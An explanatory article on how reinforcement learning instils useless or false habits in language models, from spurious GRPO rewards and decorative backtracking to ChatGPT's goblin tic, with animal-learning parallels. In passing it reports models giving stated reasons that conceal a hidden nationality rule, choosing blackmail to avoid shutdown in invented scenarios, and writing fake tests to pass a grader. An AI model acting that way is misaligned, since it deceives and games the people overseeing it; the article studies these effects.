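Training on multiple-choice questions can have an effect similar to training on random rewards. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and GRPO then rewards all the reasoning that came before a correct guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) compares training on such questions with training on problems that need a written answer. It reports that a model with half a billion parameters gained 7.2 and 2.7 points on two open-answer tests, while its scores on three multiple-choice tests changed by −0.2, 2.3 and 5.3 points. Late in training, scores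 on the multiple-choice tests also varied about three times as much between checkpoints as scores on the open-answer tests.

Lucky guesses would produce this pattern, but so might the differences in subject and difficulty between the tests. The study measured scores and did not look for rituals in the reasoning. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running random rewards alongside the real ones as a control, to estimate how much of a gain does not depend on accurate rewards.

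### What the coin tosses suggest about the three views

If accidental reward alone formed the habits, about 65% of Qwen's runs should end with code in every answer and the rest with code in none. The runs without clipping come closest to this pattern, because their direction depended on the seed. The wide spread in accuracy among Mao and colleagues' runs also fits, though they did not measure any particular habit.

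With clipping, the evidence leans towards the view that reward strengthens what the learner already tended to do. Code reasoning became more common, and GRPO drifted towards the likelier of two equally rewarded actions even in an experiment without language. All four reward probabilities above zero raised Qwen's score, but if each run had a 65% chance of settling on code by luck, all four would do so 18% of the time. The two-action experiment is stronger evidence because nothing else in it could have caused the bias.

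The outcome resembles that seen in pigeons, but the mechanism is different. Qwen's bias towards its old habits seems to come at least partly from a rule in the training software, and a developer can change that rule.

Training on random rewards provides little evidence about the third view, that false beliefs survive because the learner never tests the alternatives. When 95.6% of answers use code, about half of all groups of 16 would still contain at least one answer without it, but the model would learn nothing from comparing them because the rewards are random. More exploration can't correct a habit when the reward contains no information about it. Under accurate rewards, Qwen's use of code first rose and then gradually fell as its answers in plain words improved. This was possible because Qwen was still trying both methods and the rewards reflected how well each one worked.

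A better experiment would use two habits that make no difference to accuracy, such as two ways of laying out the same calculation. Researchers could first train copies of a model to use layout A in 30%, 50% or 70% of answers, then run training with coin-toss rewards 100 times for each group, half with clipping and half without. They would use the same number of updates in every run and count layouts instead of right answers. If only luck matters, the average use of A should stay where it started in every group. If the model's existing tendencies dominate, nearly all the runs that started at 30% or 70% should end with the layout that was already more common. If runs without clipping also drifted toward the more common layout, something else in the model or its training would have to be causing it.

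The researchers could also fix the first few coin tosses to favour the rarer layout. Skinner's account predicts that many of those runs would adopt it. To test the third view, the researchers could then add a small real reward for the layout that each run had abandoned. Some runs would continue as before, while others would have to use the abandoned layout in one of every 16 answers. If only the second group changed its habit, that would show the habit had lasted because the runs had stopped trying the other layout.

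## Reasoning text that does no work in trained language models

In ordinary training, unlike in the coin-toss experiments, right answers receive more reward than wrong ones. False habits could still form in the chain of thought, because GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit. A passage of reasoning is a superstition if reward made it more common but it did not help to earn that reward.

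### Loans for Canadians

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, argues that much of what reasoning models write is left over from training, like an organ that an animal no longer uses. Its main example is an experiment that Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do models say what they learn?*

The researchers invented loan applicants, each with an age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, had to analyze each application in writing and then approve or reject a $5,000 loan. About half the applicants were Canadian and half American, and the hidden rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on groups of eight answers. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, the requested layout up to 0.5, and a valid recommendation of either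 kind up to 0.5. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and then followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants.

The model never gave nationality as a reason. When a 65-year-old Canadian spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, its output called the deficit a minor concern. For an otherwise identical American, the output described a high risk of default and mentioned his approaching retirement.

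The essay explains the result as follows. Early in training, the model approves some Canadians by chance, giving reasons unrelated to nationality, and reward strengthens both the approval and those reasons. Over many applicants, the model also learns to base its recommendation on nationality without writing about it. Once it can do this reliably, stating the rule earns no more reward than applying it silently, so training no longer pushes the text to change, and the model keeps writing whatever it wrote at that point.

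Experiments with other rules fit this account. One rule approved only applicants who spent more than they earned. Before training, when the model discussed an applicant's finances, it usually drew the sensible conclusion, which was wrong under this rule. Training therefore discouraged such discussion and favoured answers that downplayed the finances or focused on something else, such as a master's degree. Across the rules, training tended to make the model cite the deciding attribute more often if citing it had originally accompanied right answers, and less often if it had accompanied wrong ones, though most of these changes were small.

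### Answering without the reasoning

If the analysis is only a leftover, the model should do as well without it. Arditi tested this for the essay by starting the model's response at the recommendation, so the model could not write an analysis first.

| | Recommendations that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| With analysis | 99.5% |
| Without analysis, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Without analysis, instructions asking only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

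The essay concludes that the model can mostly do without its reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation. Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop, since new instructions alone recovered nearly eight points. But guessing would score about 50%, so the model lost 37% to 52% of its advantage over guessing.

Another test suggests the model did use its analysis. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 answers whose analysis didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and had the model make a new recommendation from the old analysis. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had been ignoring its analysis, nearly all should have changed.

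The two results are compatible if the model can reach a decision in two ways. It can base a recommendation directly on nationality with moderate reliability, but when an analysis is present, it mostly follows the analysis. The stated reasons don't accurately explain the decision, but their favourable or unfavourable tone largely determines it.

Leaving out the analysis would probably have lowered the model's layout reward, so training favoured keeping some analysis, whatever it contained. This complicates the essay's suggestion that a model which wrote only what it needed would end up writing no analysis at all.

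Reasoning that has little effect on a model's answers can also predate training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that on some tasks, rewarding correct answers improved accuracy, but cutting the trained model's reasoning short left its answers essentially unchanged. The reasoning tended to have mattered little on these tasks before training too, though the correlation was only moderate (0.40).

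### Unreadable reasoning

Some models write reasoning that people can't read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and non-English characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent final answer. Cutting the reasoning off once it fell below a threshold of legibility reduced accuracy by 53%. This suggests that the illegible text helped the models reach their answers, although the cut may also have reduced accuracy by leaving calculations unfinished.

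Much of R1's gibberish may not have come from its training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test with a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5, whereas 29% had scored above 7 in the original study. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions where R1's reasoning had originally been least legible. The most likely explanation is that the first company had set the model up badly.

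The original study's author accepted that bad set-ups had contaminated the results, but still thought models made some use of illegible text. Such text could help more than no reasoning but less than legible reasoning. The repeat experiment did not test this, because it compared gibberish only with legible reasoning.

Strange reasoning can also arise without a faulty set-up. Nostalgebraist reports that OpenAI's o3 typically lapses into odd language on hard science questions. One explanation is that the wording can drift as the network changes, because a reward for the final answer doesn't penalise strange words in the reasoning. A strange word is a superstition if it spread because it happened to appear in rewarded answers, but not if it spread as a side effect of learning something else. Training records could help to distinguish the two, because the probability of an accidentally rewarded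 word should rise most after batches in which it appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

### Backtracking that rarely changes the answer

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Actually" and then check their work or try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this backtracking as a key mechanism behind the models' improved abilities.

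Backtracking rarely changes the answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, gave three models questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84–89% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it typically proposed that answer five to nine times before stopping.

The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence each time they proposed an answer, and compared the models' internal activity at high and low ratings. Adding the difference to that activity partway through a response made the models settle on an answer sooner. On average, they proposed an answer about four fewer times and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

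*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) tested this more directly by removing the internal signal that drives backtracking. Backtracking fell by about half, but the models were right just as often, in several model families and on both mathematical and other problems. The researchers also mapped the whole mechanism in one model. Three of its four parts existed before reinforcement learning, which added only the part that combines two of the others.

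Some of the removed checks may have been useful even though the average score didn't change. If one check catches a mistake and another spoils a right answer, removing both leaves the score the same. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at AIME problems and found that early, isolated corrections often accompanied right answers, while wrong answers more often had clusters of serious backtracking near the end. The half of the backtracking that remained may also include the most useful checks. A check that usually finds nothing can still be worth making, just as an animal can benefit from fleeing noises that are usually harmless.

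Backtracking also seems to respond to real uncertainty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small network that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning. On easy questions, the probe often predicted R1's answer long before the text revealed it. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations together appeared 0.020 times per step when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 otherwise. This makes backtracking look less like a superstition, but it doesn't show that backtracking helps resolve the uncertainty. The researchers found no consistent link in timing between these moments and shifts in the probe's prediction.

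*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million responses from small Qwen and Llama models at different stages of GRPO training. The models changed strategy partway through about 6.3% of responses. These changes did not become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. But prompting the models to reconsider after uncertain responses raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points.

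### Telling the explanations apart

Deleting text is a crude test of whether it matters. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, instead make small changes to the numbers in one step of the reasoning and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes:

score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The first term is large for a step the model needs even when the rest of the reasoning is sound, and the second is large for a step that can lead to the answer without that support. About 35% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote for a standard set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less, which means altering them changed the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed.

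Altering a model's reasoning text can make the text seem more useful than it is if the change confuses the model, or less useful if the model ignores the change. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the second problem in invented scenarios where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns had little effect on the model's decision. Sentences with similar meanings had much more effect when the model had generated them at that point in its reasoning.

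Macar and colleagues also found that an idea deleted from a model's reasoning often returns later in different words. They therefore had the model rewrite its reasoning repeatedly until the idea stayed out, and then compared the decisions. Remarks about self-preservation were easy to eliminate, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

Three tests together could distinguish the main explanations for a suspicious passage. The first is to delete the passage. The second is to have the model replace it with text of similar length that lacks its content. The third is to delete it after the model has practised giving short answers on unrelated tasks, which makes short answers familiar without giving the model extra practice on the task itself. The table shows the expected effect on accuracy.

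| Explanation | Delete | Replace | Delete after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is idle | none | none | none |
| The model uses its content | falls | falls | falls |
| Any text gives the network more steps in which to compute | falls | none | falls |
| Only the shortened text's unfamiliarity causes harm | falls | none | none |

A passage of reasoning that doesn't help the finished model may still have helped earlier in training. To distinguish such a leftover from a superstition, which never helped, researchers would have to repeat the tests on copies of the model saved throughout training.

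### Making useless text costly

Idle text can survive because it costs the model nothing. A length penalty changes this by giving longer answers less reward. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), a wrong answer earned 0 and a correct one earned

1 − α × σ(z)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and z is the answer's length relative to other correct answers to the same prompt, in standard deviations. The function σ converts z into a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80, one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89. A useless sentence now lowers the reward, so its contingency is negative instead of zero.

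Length penalties can remove a lot of text with little loss of accuracy. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) cut token counts by up to half while maintaining accuracy. According to *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, backtracking in that study fell from about 19 instances per answer to about six. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained only on mathematics, but its penalty also shortened answers in science, programming and other areas with little loss of accuracy.

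But the penalty applies to useful text too. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes a model that had to count the spelling mistakes in a long passage containing exactly one. Before training with the penalty, the model went through the passage word by word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. Its score on a recent mathematics competition held up, so a developer who checked only mathematics would have missed the problem.

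Another reason *Vestigial reasoning in RL* advises against length penalties is that they could encourage a model to compress its reasoning into a private code, which would make the reasoning harder to monitor. Even without a code, shorter reasoning may reveal less. OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a second model monitoring an agent's reasoning tends to do better when that reasoning is longer.

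The limited evidence so far is mixed. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* also tested models on questions that came with a hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, models trained with the penalty were more likely to say they had relied on it. Earlier work found the opposite, but it counted any mention of the hint, even if the model claimed to be ignoring it. These results don't rule out a private code, since neither study tested for one.

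### Which cases count as superstition

None of these cases clearly meets both conditions. Backtracking comes closest, because reinforcement learning built part of its mechanism in at least one model, and removing about half of the backtracking did not lower accuracy. But it may have helped earlier in training and persisted after it stopped being useful. The low-scoring steps and the remarks about self-preservation seem to have little effect, but the studies did not measure whether reward had made them more common. R1's gibberish fails the first condition insofar as it came from a badly configured server.

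The loan model's analysis as a whole fails the second condition, because the recommendation mostly followed it. The particular reasons in the analysis could still be superstitious. If any complaint about an American applicant leads to rejection, the reward is the same whether the model complains about age or education. To test this, researchers could train many copies of the model from different random seeds and compare their complaints. If some copies favoured age and others education, and swapping the two never changed a recommendation, the preference would be a superstition in the strict sense.

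## False habits caused by a faulty reward or a misleading cue

Some habits look superstitious but come from a faulty reward or a misleading cue. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is the best-documented case.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI investigated its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures appeared in metaphors, where a single "little goblin" could be charming, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

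The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy came with instructions to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The playful instructions were part of the cause. To find the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

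### Why this was not a run of luck

Comparing the rewards for answers with and without a word comes close to measuring the word's contingency with reward. If the reward were unrelated to mentions of creatures, it should have been higher for answers that mention them in about half of the datasets, but it was higher in 76.2%. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, and with that many, chance alone would produce 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. Accidental pairings would mostly have cancelled out across datasets, but the reward was usually higher for answers that mention creatures, so the habit is a case of faulty reward.

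However, the audit doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI's account is consistent with both explanations. It describes unknowingly giving high rewards for creature metaphors, but it also describes a loop that starts with rewards for playful style, where some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. If the tic only accompanied the playfulness, it was a superstition, though one created by a steady correlation instead of a lucky streak. Researchers could check by replacing the goblin in each answer with an equally playful image that has no creature in it. If the new version scored lower, the goblin had contributed to the original score.

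### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But over training, the model's use of the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt.

We would expect this pattern if training raised the word's score by the same amount everywhere. A model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so adding 2.3 to a rare word's score makes the word about ten times as likely (e^2.3 ≈ 10), however rare it was. To use invented figures, goblins might go from appearing in one answer in 1,000 to one in 100 under Nerdy, and from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 elsewhere.

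Training also made goblins more common outside the Nerdy prompt, where this reward had not been given for mentioning them. This spread is superstitious, but it came from rewarding the habit under the Nerdy prompt, whereas Skinner proposed that his pigeons' habits came from coincidences in timing.

The habit also spread when developers reused the model's own writing. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. This makes every word of an example more likely, including words that had nothing to do with why it was chosen. Unlike GRPO, supervised fine-tuning has no low-scoring answers to make useless words less likely again. The fine-tuned model then mentions goblins more often, and those mentions can end up in the next set of examples. OpenAI found many mentions of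 goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The habit may have spread less evenly in actual use than in training. Learn AI Repeat's newsletter post *chatgpt goblins* reports that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If these figures are right, the habit spread most to the styles that resembled Nerdy. But much else changed between the two models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the reward.

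### Recreating the goblins

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the habit in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to find out what makes it spread. They fine-tuned copies of each model on answers that contained the word "Goblin", using a different system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) for each copy. They then measured how closely the habit stayed tied to that prompt:

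narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others, a difference of only 9.6 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues explain this by a default persona, the character a model adopts when it has no special instructions, which they think also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. In their account, training in a setting close to the default persona changes that persona, so the habit appears under other prompts too.

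To test the idea, they measured how much each prompt changed a model's internal activity, compared with no system prompt, before any fine-tuning. They did this for goblins and three other behaviours, with 15 training prompts for each. The larger the change, the narrower the habit tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

By this account, a habit learned under a distinctive personality like Nerdy should have stayed there. Goblins learned under a training prompt describing a playful mentor were indeed 61.9 points more common under that prompt than under others. Earlier training could explain why OpenAI's goblins spread beyond Nerdy. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt and then continued the goblin training under other prompts, the average narrowness was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without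 the first stage. Goblins in OpenAI's reused examples might similarly have helped the habit rewarded under Nerdy to spread. The comparison is loose, though, because these small models learned by imitation and OpenAI's goblins began with reinforcement learning.

### Getting rid of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. The last two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

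Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids any talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The instruction only suppressed the habit, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

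A small outside test suggests that the habit depended heavily on the setting. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, five GPT models each gave ten one-word answers, all beginning with g. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.4 three times, while GPT-5.5 never chose it and preferred "garden". With Codex's system prompt, none of the models chose "goblin". The post also describes about an hour of failed attempts to get the models to mention goblins in basic one-question chats, possibly because the word may still be rare after a 175% rise in use.

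Instructions don't always stop a habit that reward has strengthened. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems. The model could get full marks from the grader by writing its own test function that checked nothing. After training, 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt combined a fake test with a wrong solution. Under a prompt that explicitly prohibited such cheating, 53.6% did.

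Zhao and colleagues got much better results by changing the training to penalize the model whenever, working without a system prompt, it drifted from its behavior before training. Cheating then stayed at or below 0.2% under all four prompts they tried, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The developer doesn't need to know about the cheating in advance, which would be useful for a habit as unexpected as mentioning goblins. In the goblin experiment, a similar penalty cut Llama's mentions of goblins under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while leaving them at 64.0% under the training prompt.

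It is unclear whether OpenAI's later models still have the habit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed evidence available up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models. The complaints they discuss about GPT-6 Astra, released in September, concern dense wording and repeated explanations. A lack of complaints about goblins would be weak evidence that the habit is gone, since it took an internal count to establish the first increase. For any suspected tic, Wu and colleagues recommend measuring the share of responses that contain it and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. The second measure is more informative for goblins because some responses, such as stories about goblins, should mention them.

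### Reward models that favour the wrong feature

OpenAI doesn't explain how the Nerdy reward came to favour creatures, but a reward model may have learned from a misleading cue. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives a simple example in which an agent carries a glass of water across a grid towards a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded trips mostly show agents walking straight to the goal and stopping there, calm water coincides with success.

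Training fits the reward model to people's choices between pairs of trips, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the total reward it gives a trip. Suppose trip A ends at the goal with calm water, and trip B ends elsewhere with ripples. A reward model that gives 2 for reaching the goal and nothing for calm water predicts that people will prefer A with a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A reward model that gives 2 for calm water and nothing for the goal makes exactly the same prediction. The judgement can't favour one over the other, but an agent trained on the second can earn its reward by standing still. What was a misleading cue for the reward model has become a faulty reward for the agent.

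Chen and colleagues created six tasks of this kind. In some, the misleading feature was a colour or a position, such as keys that were usually yellow in training. They trained each method five times per task, and its score depended mainly on how often the reward model learned the wrong feature. Their own method collects judgements on the trips predicted to be most informative and sorts them all into one ranking. On a task with a strip of lava to cross, it averaged 17.7 (standard deviation 2.0), compared with 8.7 (standard deviation 12.8) for the standard method. The statistical evidence for the improvement was not strong, and every method did badly at finding a door that was usually in the upper wall during training.

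The people who rate a language model's answers can introduce bias. Wu and colleagues describe research on older chatbots in which answers that matched the user's stated opinion often received higher ratings. A model trained on such ratings learns to agree with people because the ratings do reward agreement. Wu and colleagues also describe a study of 21 words that language models overuse in scientific abstracts, which points to training on human preferences as a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

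### Needless web searches

A model can also learn a bad habit from an accurate reward if the training questions contain a misleading cue. Yang and colleagues deliberately added such cues when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, giving it a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, where searching is useful, and 500 mathematics questions, where running code is useful. In each training run, they added one cue to all the questions of one kind. The cues for factual questions were a made-up web-index label, a tag with the word "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these affects whether a question needs a search, but each reliably marked the questions where a search was useful, unlike Morse and Skinner's blue light, which came on regardless of when food was available.

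After training, Yang and colleagues presented mathematics questions with and without the cue. The table gives the rate of searches, in percent.

| Cue used in training | Harder problems, no cue | Harder problems, with cue | Grade-school problems, no cue | Grade-school problems, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |
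| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Before training, the rate with a cue was never above 0.4%, so the agent did not start with this habit.

The final answers often showed little sign of it. The web-index label lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The answer-tag instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

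GRPO never compared attempts at the same question with and without the label. All eight attempts at a question began from the same prompt, and those that searched tended to score higher than those that didn't. The updates therefore correctly made searching more likely after similar prompts. But the reward didn't determine whether "similar" meant having the same label or the same kind of content. The label identified the factual questions just as well as their content did, and it was probably easier to recognise.

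An imperfect cue could still create the habit. Yang and colleagues varied how often the answer-tag instruction accompanied questions that called for a search. At 80%, the instruction raised searches on the harder mathematics problems by 11.7 points, but at 70% the effect was gone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold could easily be different.

### Why code cues had little effect

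Yang and colleagues also planted cues that suggest programming in the mathematics questions: a Python notebook header, the first line of a Python script, and a tag with the word "CODE". They expected the cues to trigger needless Python calls on factual questions, but on questions like those used in training, Python calls changed by only −0.3, +5.2 and +0.7 points, respectively. The 5.2-point rise is weak evidence of a learned habit, because the script line raised Python calls by 4.1 points in an agent that had never seen it in training.

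They suspected that the agent had not learned to use Python well enough for a habit to form. Over the 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. If calling Python did not yet bring more reward, training had no successful behaviour to connect to the cue.

Another possibility was that the code cues were weaker. To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues, putting the search cues in the mathematics questions and the code cues in the factual ones. The search cues caused no clear increase in Python calls, which fits the idea that the agent first has to learn the tool. The code cues raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent did learn to search. A strong habit seems to require both a tool the agent has learned to use and a cue whose meaning suits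 that tool.

The finding that a cue's meaning matters supports the view that reward strengthens what the learner already tended to do. A model that has read much of the web presumably associates a web index with searching before this training starts, and reward teaches it to act on that association. It is less certain that competence matters, because the evidence comes from one model, two tools and one run per cue, and mathematics differs from factual questions in many other ways. A more direct test would be to train the agent until it had clearly mastered Python and then check whether the code cues influenced its behaviour.

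### A penalty for unnecessary calls

Under the original reward, a correct answer earned 1 no matter how many unnecessary searches came before it. Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call, so a correct answer after two unnecessary searches earned nothing. GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, judged each call from the question, the tool and the agent's input to the tool. It counted a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool.

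The penalty almost eliminated the effect. With each of the three search cues, searches on mathematics questions fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on those questions rose. With the web-index label, for example, accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

The agent never saw a mathematics question with a search cue during training, so the penalty could not have punished that exact mistake. The agent may have learned to consider whether a question needs a search, or it may just have become reluctant to search. Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effect only on mathematics, where both explanations predict the same result. The agent's accuracy on factual questions that do need a search would distinguish them. The penalty also applied throughout training, so it prevented a habit from forming, and the experiment did not test whether it could remove an established one.

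### The game-playing agents that waited in a corner

Bontrager and colleagues had already used the word "superstition" in 2019 to describe the game-playing agents that paid a banker and then waited in a corner. They thought an agent had probably wandered off after paying, happened to be in the corner when the payout arrived, and kept returning there.

But the timing of the run meant that reaching the corner also predicted the payout. On this reading, the corner was a misleading cue that the agent's own route made reliable, much as the maze agents' routes made their location a guide to the right goal. The agents' choice of banker fits this reading. They always used the one who turned 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps and ignored another who turned 7 into 15 after 60, for twice the profit per step. Bontrager and colleagues suggested that on a larger board, the agents might also have learned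 to use the slower bankers, because they could have found a place far enough away to match the longer wait.

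## Whether extinction erases learning or covers it, in animals

To find out whether extinction erases a habit or only suppresses it, researchers change the conditions afterwards and see whether the old behaviour returns. Some experiments are instrumental, where an action such as pressing a lever earns a reward. Others are Pavlovian, where a signal such as a tone comes before food or a shock, whatever the animal does. The fear experiments described here usually measure how much of the tone a rat spends freezing, or staying completely still.

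### Extinction as unlearning

The erasure view has a precise form in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It represents an animal's expectation of an outcome by a single number, V, the associative strength of the signal. When there is only one signal, each trial changes V by

ΔV = η × (x − V)

where x is 1 if the outcome comes and 0 if it doesn't, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

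Suppose η is 0.5 and a rat has never heard the tone, so V starts at 0. Three tones with shocks raise V to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. When the shocks stop, the prediction error becomes negative, and three tones alone lower V to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. After ten, V is below 0.001, so under this rule the rat is almost the same as one that has never heard the tone.

### Extinction as new learning

The suppression view is most closely associated with the psychologist Mark Bouton. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Bouton (2002) argues that extinction adds a second lesson, which the animal stores alongside the first. A tone that once meant shock and later meant no shock becomes ambiguous, and the context determines which meaning applies, just as people take the word "Fire!" differently in a cinema and at a shooting gallery. Bouton counts the room, the effects of any drug and the passage of time as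 context. The second lesson depends on context more than the first does, so fear carries over to new places more easily than safety does.

The standard view is now that extinction covers the original learning rather than erasing it. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (2026) describes extinction as a new memory, tied to its context, that competes with the original one. In their 2021 review, *Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Pavlovian and Instrumental Extinction Learning*, Bouton, Maren and McNally conclude that neither Pavlovian nor instrumental extinction depends "substantially" on erasure, though this wording allows for a little.

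### How the old behaviour returns

An extinguished response can return with the passage of time alone, which is called spontaneous recovery. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, paired a tone with a shock three times for 16 rats, then played the tone alone 24 times the next day. The rats froze for 24% of the time during the last four tones, and for 28% when tested thirty days later. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, found this small rise to be statistically reliable. Recovery was sometimes much larger in Bouton's laboratory, where the response on the first test trial could be as strong as at the end of conditioning, though it was usually weaker by the second.

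A reminder of the shock had a bigger effect. Eight other rats froze only 13% of the time during the last tones in extinction. The next day they received two shocks without any tone, and the day after that they froze 54% of the time during the tone. Bouton thinks this effect, called reinstatement, requires fear of the box, because in his experiments it occurred only if the shocks came in the box where he later tested the tone. But this fear has much less effect on a signal that hasn't gone through extinction, so it seems to revive the tone's old meaning rather than simply making the rats freeze.

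The best evidence for renewal of an instrumental habit comes from Bouton, Todd and colleagues' *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (2011). They trained 32 hungry rats to press a lever that delivered a food pellet about every 30 seconds. After five daily sessions, the food stopped. Half the rats had four sessions of extinction in the same box, and the other half had them in a box with a different smell, floor and wall pattern. Each rat then spent ten minutes in each box, still without food.

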